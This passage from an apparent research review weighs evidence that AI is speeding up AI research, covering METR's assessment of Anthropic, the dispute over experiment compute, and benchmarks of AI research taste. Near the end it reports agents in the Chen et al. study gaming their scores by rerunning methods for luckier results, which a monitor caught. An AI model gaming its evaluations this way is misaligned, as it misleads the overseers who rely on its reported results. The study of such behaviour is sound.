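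One unusually good model could have produced the whole effect. If scores normally rise by 15 points a year and a single model comes out 10 points above the trend, that year's gain is 25 points, or 1.7 times the usual, even if the pace afterwards is unchanged. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, but he argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and preferred a compromise in which a jump at Mythos is followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. That is still a large acceleration, and well inside METR's range.

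Anthropic's figures are close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI has plausibly caused. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both organisations worked from Anthropic's data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

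### What METR credits to AI, and what readers can't check

METR guessed that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it 1.8 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use 1.7, the result of treating the 80% as a share of the doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). This speedup was much larger than they had expected, and all of them now think AI systems will probably outperform the best human researchers sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

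METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on the case for computing power, but it is also among the hardest to check. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, important intermediate measurements, and the details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for crediting AI are missing too. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. METR also published no separate figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning, so readers can't tell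 whether AI has helped with one much more than the other.

The missing evidence might not settle the question. METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are also uncertain about it. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety work and work to make models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

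METR found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs that this might change. The doubling in the assessment is therefore an estimate for people working with agents, not for agents alone.

### Did AI do it, or did the extra chips?

The most serious criticism of METR's 80% estimate is about experiment compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy them more chips, and that AI explains less than half of the acceleration once this extra experiment compute is accounted for. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that leaves open whether experiment compute grew faster.

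Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

This is the case *r* = 0, with a weight of 0.45 on compute. If AI doubles what researchers can do and the number of chips stays the same, research goes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. But there are now twice as many good ideas to test per chip, so an extra chip is worth more than it costs. If the price of chips stays the same, it is worth buying more until there are twice as many. Doubling the chips speeds research up by another factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, so the overall rate of progress doubles.

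On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that doubling and chips for 45%. If this split is applied to METR's 80%, 44% of the acceleration comes from AI, 36% from experiment compute, and 20% from other causes, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument.

METR's interviews give the argument some support. One Anthropic researcher said that people can now try ten ideas at once and see what works, and another said that only ideas and computing power, not code, still hold them back. Tadepalli thinks METR found no shortage of computing power for experiments because Anthropic was able to add more.

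The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that Anthropic could get more chips at the same price. A company may have to take chips for experiments from training or from serving paying customers, and each chip it moves costs it more than the last. Tadepalli accepts this, but calculates that the cost would have to rise about two and a half times with every doubling of experiment compute before AI's share reached 80%.

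Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips. If AI multiplies labour by *K* and the company multiplies its experiment compute by only *K*^*f*, AI's share of the speedup from the two together is

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45*f*).

A company that adjusts fully has *f* = 1 and a share of 55%. The share reaches 80% only if *f* is about 0.31, which means the company has made less than a third of the adjustment. Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that a company would have adjusted so little after a year, since few of its decisions get more attention than how it allocates chips.

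METR's number could also be right if the split between labour and compute were different, but labour would need an exponent of around 0.9. Companies that spend sensibly should spend on each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes, and Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on computing power for research. That suggests labour's exponent is below 0.55, which would make AI's share even smaller.

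Part of the dispute is about how to assign credit when one cause leads to another. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted the effects of extra chips as effects of AI, because the chips were worth buying only once AI had made researchers more productive. In the example, taking AI away and leaving the extra chips would cut the speed from 2 to 1.37, and Anthropic would then have little reason to keep paying for those chips. Both ways of counting are defensible. Counting both effects makes sense for estimating everything that agents have led to, but estimating the effect of a limit on experiment compute requires separating them, because with AI and the old number of chips the speed would be 1.46.

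Tadepalli's criticism relies on growth in experiment compute, but Tadepalli infers that growth from Anthropic's incentives rather than from records of what it bought. Experiment compute was presumably also growing before October 2025, and the earlier rate of progress already reflects that growth. Experiment compute could therefore explain an acceleration only if it began growing faster than before.

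### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra works out what METR's estimate implies about labour. A model's capabilities depend on both the computing power used to train it and the methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast as before for overall progress to be twice as fast. If methods previously contributed half of the progress, they have to improve three times as fast (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2), and if they contributed two thirds, two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup is due to AI.

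Labour has to rise by even more, because new methods also take experiments. If labour and experiment compute each have an exponent of 0.5, and experiment compute hasn't grown faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup, so a two- to threefold speedup takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, since faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

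That match is weaker than it looks. Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain, and people's estimates of their own productivity depend heavily on what they think the question means. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast, for example, may take just as long as before to decide what the results mean. When Anthropic reported an earlier fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it.

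Cotra and Tadepalli infer very different figures for labour from the same doubling. If experiment compute rose in step with labour, as Tadepalli argues, a two- or threefold increase in both would make methods improve two or three times as fast. But if experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend, agents must have raised the productivity of the people who use them by far more.

Hiring would be a poor substitute for either. Cotra describes a tenfold gain as giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times as many people do only √10, or 3.2, times as much useful work because they lose time to coordination. With the same chips and equal weights, a company would pay ten times as much in salaries, and its research would go 1.5 times as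 fast at *r* = −1, 1.8 times at *r* = 0, and 1.9 times at *r* = 0.5, the case of these three where labour replaces chips most easily.

METR's result is also some evidence against the strictest form of the argument that computing power limits progress. At *r* = −1 with equal weights, no amount of labour can more than double research output unless chips are added too. Methods that improve two and a half or three times as fast would exceed that limit, so either labour replaces chips more easily than *r* = −1 implies, or experiment compute grew faster as well. The low end of METR's range is consistent with *r* = −1. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast and methods contribute half of it, methods have to improve 1.6 times as fast, which would take four times the labour.

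Comparing the growth rates of Anthropic's experiment compute in the year before October 2025 and the year after would narrow this down considerably. If the two rates are similar, agents have been making up for a shortage of chips, and the limit that Douglas described in 2024 is looser than he thought. If the later rate is much higher, labour and chips grew together at Anthropic, and its experience is weak evidence of what agents could do for a company that can't get more chips.

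## How well people and AI systems choose and interpret experiments

A company that can't get more chips can still get more out of the ones it has by choosing better experiments. Until 2025, the evidence about who chooses well consisted of reputations, salaries and small surveys. Since then, several groups have tested people and AI systems directly. Their tests set the problem in advance, so they measure experimental taste but not problem choice.

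### Guessing the result in advance

The case for speed assumes that nobody can reliably tell which ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of ideas that had been compared in the same published paper, such as two methods for tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and asked which idea had done better on more benchmarks. Twenty-five language researchers judged 45 pairs from areas they knew. Five of them judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

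Counting only the best person in each of the five research areas raises the figure to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues picked those people by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs each, the top scorer would get 69% right on average, so the 60% is no evidence that any of the experts could judge the pairs better than chance.

Past results contain a pattern that a model can learn. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 older pairs of ideas with known outcomes and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The trained model was right on 29 of the experts' 45 pairs (64.4%) and on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, each of which included an idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Without this training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time scored close to 50%. The scoring was a little harsh on the models, because an answer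 counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places.

The system's and the experts' scores differ by only seven pairs, so the comparison with people is much less certain than the 77% figure. The test may also be harder than the choice researchers normally face, because every idea in it had been good enough to appear in a paper. A researcher's own list also includes hopeless ideas, which should be easier to spot.

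By late 2026, models no longer needed special training to predict experimental results better than chance. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) used eight old Kaggle competitions, in which people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. They had AI models propose changes to a middling solution, ran the changes, and asked five models to predict each new score from the code and a description of the change. Of 288 ideas, 269 gave usable results. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the outcomes (*R*² = 0.49).

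Bansal and colleagues calculate how much these predictions would help someone choosing from a long list of ideas. Under simple assumptions, the idea a model ranks first beats the average idea by √*R*² times as much as the best idea does, on average. That is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five. The figures may overstate how useful the models would be in practice, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, and few researchers fill their lists with such ideas. Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. For Opus 5.5, *R*² was 0.94 on the task of spotting toxic comments and 0.39 on the task of identifying dog breeds.

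All five models underestimated large changes. When a score moved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted a move of about 1.2 on average. Any sensible forecaster who is unsure will predict smaller changes than the largest ones that occur, so this isn't evidence of excessive caution. Someone choosing an experiment needs to know how much a score actually improves when a model predicts a large gain. For every standard deviation of improvement that Opus 5.5 predicted, the score improved by about 0.8 on average (*R*² divided by the slope of the fitted line, or 0.49/0.61). For the other four models the figure is between 0.6 and 0.7. The gains that all five models predicted were therefore slightly too large.

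### How TasteVal works

Besides predicting individual results, a researcher has to use each result to choose the next experiment, and stop when the computing budget runs out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this whole cycle. Jaffe and Sherburn work at P-Zero Research, whose then-unpublished test had influenced Lifland's estimate of the gap between researchers.

The main difficulty was separating judgement from programming. In an ordinary test of AI agents, a model can win because it writes better code. TasteVal therefore splits the work between two roles:

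1. The Researcher, who is the person or model under test, describes an experiment in words.
2. A monitoring model rejects the description if it contains code or leaves important decisions open.
3. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results without interpreting them.
4. The Researcher reads the report and decides what to do next.

An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on the GPU or 120 hours in total. The Researcher can think for as long as the total allows, but every experiment uses some of the 40 GPU hours.

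Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published another task that they had decided not to use. In that task, the Researcher has a pool of about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million tokens for training a small model. The score is the model's average loss across the languages, with each language weighted equally, although the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. An obvious first experiment gives every language the same share, about 55.5 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher might next test whether that is too much repetition, whether filtering out spam helps more, or whether the learning rate is wrong, but doesn't have time to test everything.

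After each experiment, the Researcher sees a score on one set of data. The final result is the score of the Researcher's chosen solution on a second, hidden set, so doing well on the first set by luck doesn't improve the final result.

The human baselines came from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each had research experience related to the task and was paid to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They had the same Coder and the same 40 hours, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, with an average of three attempts per task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's typical result from six attempts is therefore compared with the best result from about three people.

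### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure asks how much experiment compute each side needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed / hours the model needed.

Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. If the model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours and the expert took all 40, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model's final score after 40 hours is one the expert reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

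They take the geometric mean of the multipliers, first over the attempts at each task and then over the tasks. A model that needs a quarter of the expert's time on one task and four times as much on another therefore scores 1, whereas an ordinary average of 4 and 0.25 would be 2.1.

The measure stops working when the model's and the expert's performance are too far apart. Every model that does worse than the expert's first solution gets the same multiplier, however bad it is. A model that far exceeds the expert's best score gets no credit for the margin. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore also use GPT-4 and Opus 5.0 as reference points, compare each model with a reference from about the same time, and multiply the ratios. If a new model is 1.5 times as efficient as a reference that is twice as efficient as the experts, the new model's multiplier is 3.

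| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (best expert attempt = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

A multiplier of 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 typically needed about 17 hours to match what the best expert attempt had achieved in 40. It also cost $282 per attempt, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were probably ahead of the experts too, but their intervals include 1. The intervals are wide because there were only eight tasks (seven for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which refused one), and a model's multiplier often varied by orders of magnitude between tasks. Jaffe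 and Sherburn trust the trend across models more than the figure for any one model.

Two checks make the result more credible. An AI auditor looked for solutions that broke a task's rules to score better and found none among the leading models' final solutions. Working through a separate Coder doesn't seem to have handicapped the models, since Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 in the normal set-up and 0.80 when it wrote and ran all the code itself.

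### Why the two trends differ

Since December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Before that it doubled every 14 months. Final scores, by contrast, have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear change of pace.

Diminishing returns to research on a fixed problem probably explain how the same attempts produce both trends. Suppose an expert makes half of their eventual progress in the first 2 hours, 80% by hour 8, and the rest by hour 40. A model that finishes with half of the expert's progress has a multiplier of 2/40, or 0.05. The multiplier is 0.2 if the model reaches 80% and 1 if it matches the expert. Going from 50% to 80% raises the final score by a factor of 1.6 and the multiplier by a factor of 4. Going from 80% to 100% raises the score by a factor of 1.25 and the multiplier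 by a factor of 5, because the expert needed 32 hours for the last 20%.

The results in the table follow this pattern. Between o1 and GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose by a factor of 4 and the final score by a factor of 3.2. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose by a factor of 8 but the score by a factor of only 1.6. Models may have improved at a fairly steady pace and simply reached the part of the curve where a small improvement is worth many hours.

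Another of Jaffe and Sherburn's analyses fits this explanation. When they recalculated both trends as if the attempts had stopped sooner, while scores were presumably still rising quickly, the compute multiplier doubled more slowly and final scores doubled faster, in 10.5 months if the attempts stopped after 5 hours. If the models had suddenly gained a new ability in December 2025, there would be no particular reason for the two trends to move closer together like this.

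The faster trend still matters to a company that is short of chips, because hours saved on one experiment can be used for another. But when the curve is flat, a little luck in the final score makes a large difference to the multiplier, just as a small error in loss can greatly change the estimated speedup of a new update rule. The trend also doesn't mean that solutions get twice as good every three months. Forecasters are already using the faster figure. Putting it into the AI Futures Model, whose creators helped design TasteVal, raises from 51% to 88% the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. That calculation assumes the trend continues and applies equally to frontier research and to choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't test.

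### What the experts did better

The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest people used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs. They later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation if it came from a single run. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

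People and models also organised their work differently. The best human attempts averaged 49 proposed experiments, usually with one change in each, and people cancelled about five per attempt before the experiments finished. Fable 5.1 proposed 24, put several training runs into each, and cancelled fewer than one per attempt, usually because of a bug. Testing one change per experiment makes it easier to see what caused a result and to stop a bad idea early.

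Fable 5.1 probably did well despite these habits because TasteVal rewards good statistics less than real research does. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick scoring and little noise, so someone who assumed every measured improvement was real would seldom be wrong. The same habits would lead to many more mistakes in noisier work, such as the Tencent experiments on modified Transformers.

Newer models make better use of the whole budget. Older ones such as o1 often spent it adjusting the settings of their first solution. 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

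More thinking also helps. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Under this rule, it often wrote down a numerical prediction before a result arrived, as Nanda recommends people do, and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as before, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain. This is some evidence against Sourbut's doubt that thinking harder can replace experience, at least on small problems with plenty of published literature.

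Models' ability to predict experimental results has improved much more slowly than one would expect from the compute multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test, given each experiment's description and the results so far. The best models have closed about half of the gap between a crude forecast, which repeats the previous score, and a perfect one, which would still be slightly wrong because of random variation between runs. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030.

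The most important test may be the one in which Jaffe and Sherburn hid the measure of success, because researchers at AI companies often have to decide for themselves how to tell whether a model has improved. In new versions of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and gave them no scores along the way. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess at the hidden test's contents. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and the resulting scores were often a poor guide to the hidden score.

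### Choosing the next step in real research

Anthropic tested models' research judgement on its own researchers' work. It used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had investigated open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when a researcher had started on a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each one for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. It judged the model's step better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

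Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% figure doesn't mean that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers that often in general. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

If all research consisted of these two kinds of moment, the models would have the better suggestion more than half the time only if detours made up over two thirds of the total (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.5). Researchers as successful as Anthropic's presumably don't go wrong that often.

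Another weakness is that the judge knew the result of the person's step but had to guess the result of the model's, because nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since every model faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. The rise suggests that newer models are better at avoiding some mistakes that skilled people make.

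### Starting from a person's idea

If people have better ideas than AI systems, agents should do better when they start from a person's idea. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a paper written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Their agents, powered by Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception, out of small language models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, receive the model's scores on several safety benchmarks, and post the result for the others to read.

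A method's score was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, as a share of that gap. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten, and they had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average.

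The contest was very uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The people submitted ideas without being able to test and revise them, while the agents' result on each problem was the best of about 150 scored methods. If every method were equally good and only luck separated the scores, the best of 150 would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four human ideas only about 1. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero. Some were disqualified for damaging the model's other abilities, a fault that a researcher would find in a first test and then try to fix. So the result is mainly evidence that testing many ideas quickly is valuable.

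The second experiment is fairer. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs, each from one of the human ideas, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups reached similar scores. Starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't help either.

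A person's starting idea may have mattered little because both groups had read the same survey of published methods, and because an agent that needs only half an hour per test can quickly move on from a poor idea. A team that can run only three large experiments would depend much more on its starting idea. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

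An earlier Anthropic project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one had a similar outcome. According to Anthropic, two people working for a week closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, and a group of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study understood noise well enough to exploit it. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Fable 5.1's failure to repeat experiments in TasteVal may therefore have less to do with ignorance than with what the task rewarded, since an agent scored on its best result has no reason to check whether that result was luck.

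### Optimisation or taste?

Two machine learning researchers, David Pfau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, object that scores like TasteVal's measure optimisation rather than taste. Optimisation means finding whatever raises a score someone else chose. People who admire a researcher's taste usually also mean that the researcher notices when the score is misleading, or has ideas that nobody would have found by trying to raise it.

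Jaffe and Sherburn's own results give the objection considerable support. They had a model with web access sort 540 final solutions into four classes: *tuned* (a known recipe with adjusted settings), *composed* (a new combination of published parts), *modified* (a published part with a changed structure) and *invented* (a part that doesn't exist in the literature). It classed none as invented. If even 1% of solutions had been inventions, a random sample of 540 would almost certainly have included one. The model also found no inventions among about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that progress on TasteVal has come mostly from "shallow and moderate optimization".

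Programs without judgement can also do well on problems like these, as an older statistical search method did on Karpathy's autoresearch task. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study also stayed close to published work, and 98% of their methods for reducing flattery used one technique from the literature.

Jaffe and Sherburn count the choice of problems as part of research taste but state that TasteVal covers only the experimental part. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste in language models, had already classed experimental design and the analysis of results as "tactical taste" and described taste as a multiplier on the efficiency of computing power. Nanda's definition of taste includes these skills too.

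The human results strengthen the reply, because none of the experts' solutions counted as invented either. The model classed 72% of them as composed, 20% as tuned and 8% as modified. If combining known parts well under a tight budget isn't taste, these experts didn't show any, and much of the daily work of researchers at AI companies doesn't require it. Anthropic makes the related argument that breakthroughs such as the Transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental.

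Blind search doesn't explain the scores well either. GPT-4 proposed about 85 experiments per attempt and had a multiplier of 0.03, while Opus 5.5 proposed 24 and had a multiplier of 2.3. Opus 5.5 may have put more runs into each experiment, but both had the same Coder and the same 40 hours, so it must have made better use of them. The NanoGPT speedrun produced Muon while working toward a fixed score, so a fixed score can't fully explain the lack of inventions in TasteVal, though 40 hours is a short time to invent anything.

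The reply justifies calling the skill experimental taste, but not using the result as a measure of research taste as a whole. A forecaster who uses it that way assumes that the untested parts improve just as fast. Other studies test those parts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models' preferences among research proposals with those of experienced researchers, and *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with what researchers later published.

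TasteVal could also help settle the dispute if experts attempted the four tasks with the hidden score, which only models have done so far. If experts lost much less than half of their efficiency on those tasks, much of the models' lead in the main test would be due to having a score to optimise. The objection would be considerably weaker if experts lost as much efficiency as the models did.

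## How well people and AI systems choose problems

In TasteVal, the testers had already decided what was worth working on. The ability to make that decision well is harder to test, because the value of a research direction can take years to show. Anyone grading Schulman's choice of a running robot in 2015 would have had to wait until late 2022 to see the work help train ChatGPT. Rather than wait, testers compare a model's choices with what experts prefer, what other researchers cite, or what a field later publishes.

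Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong. In a study by Wen and colleagues, language researchers judged pairs of published ideas and did no better than chance at picking the one that had worked. *IdeaTaste* mentions earlier studies in which experts at first rated models' ideas highly, but the advantage narrowed once somebody carried the ideas out.

Work that other people can quickly reuse gets more citations, and researchers are more likely to cite authors they have heard of. *TastyBench*, from 2025, ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning by how fast their citations grew over 15 months, then asked models to recover the ranking from summaries of the methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. But every paper already had at least 20 citations, so the test didn't measure whether models could recognise a complete failure.

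Later publications show which problems researchers chose, but those choices depend partly on fashion and on how many chips the researchers had. A model may also have seen these papers in training. In the discussion of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?*, the commenter djr suggests checking for this by giving a model only a paper's title and authors and asking it to recall as many details as it can. Guesses from a model trained before the paper appeared would show how much can be inferred from the title alone.

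### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

TASTE relies on expert preference. Baig and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. They collected 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship in AI safety.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have led to these proposals. The researchers added some of their own and kept 45.
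3. Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in total.
4. Ten safety researchers scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, with four people assigned to each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
5. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 out of 166.

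The filtering was necessary because, before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgements made after discussion, and to an estimated 77% for the final 92 pairs.

The 77% is an estimate because often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues therefore took a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher, and checked which proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

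Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one person had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily fix. In 23%, they had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work on new cases. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

Agreement is evidence of good judgement only if people make different mistakes. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each of two researchers independently picks it with probability *q*. They then agree with probability

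*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

Agreement of 77% corresponds to a *q* of about 87%, so a model with perfect judgement would match these researchers' choices only about 87% of the time. But if the researchers share a prejudice, such as favouring a technique that is popular where they work, they could agree 77% of the time and be right only half the time.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, choosing the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. The others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are very good at carrying out tasks, scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Even Fable 5's score may be partly luck, because if all 19 had guessed at random, there would have been about a 40% chance of at least one reaching 60%. Fable 5 also improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, and rose by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at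 a time, which is somewhat better evidence of real skill.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is harder to attribute to chance, but some of it may have arisen because the model misunderstood the task. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. The instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did anyway. When the testers removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

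When Baig and colleagues posted the study on LessWrong, a reader objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone, then an hour to discuss them. Six minutes per proposal is enough to spot a confused plan but probably not to check whether a promising one has already failed elsewhere. No one carried out the proposals, so TASTE can't show that the preferred ones would have led to better research.

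### Guessing what a field will do next

*IdeaTaste* compares models' research proposals with what people went on to study. It covers four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which learn to predict how an environment will change) and automated research. For each area, the researchers built a library of 30,000 to 95,000 papers published up to the end of 2025. Agents searched the library and wrote proposals, which the researchers compared with 1,136 to 5,188 papers per area from January to August 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total.

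The first comparison measures how much the citations in proposals and published papers overlap. If a proposal cites 30 papers and a published paper cites 50, with 10 in common, the overlap is 10 out of 70 distinct papers, or 14%. The researchers matched each proposal with its closest published paper, and each published paper with its closest proposal, then averaged the overlaps.

The second comparison is between ideas. A language model summarised each document under five headings: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model then judged whether two documents agreed under each heading. Rarer agreement counts for more. Its weight is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of human papers that agree with another human paper under that heading, so the weight is 1 if half of them do and 4 if one in sixteen does.

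Human papers don't resemble each other much by these measures, so the researchers used the similarity among the 2026 papers as the human level. On average, the models reached 26% of that level for reading lists and 18% for ideas.

The agents came much closer to the research community's choices on broad direction. In automated research, the researchers labelled each document by its task and method. When agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash had assigned topics and could read each other's proposals, they covered most of the community's work if tasks and methods were counted separately, but only about half if both had to match as a pair.

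The similarity falls quickly as the comparison gets more specific. The table shows the share of human papers in automated research that matched at least one other document under each heading, when the agents had an assigned topic.

| Heading | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 14.1% | 4.8% |
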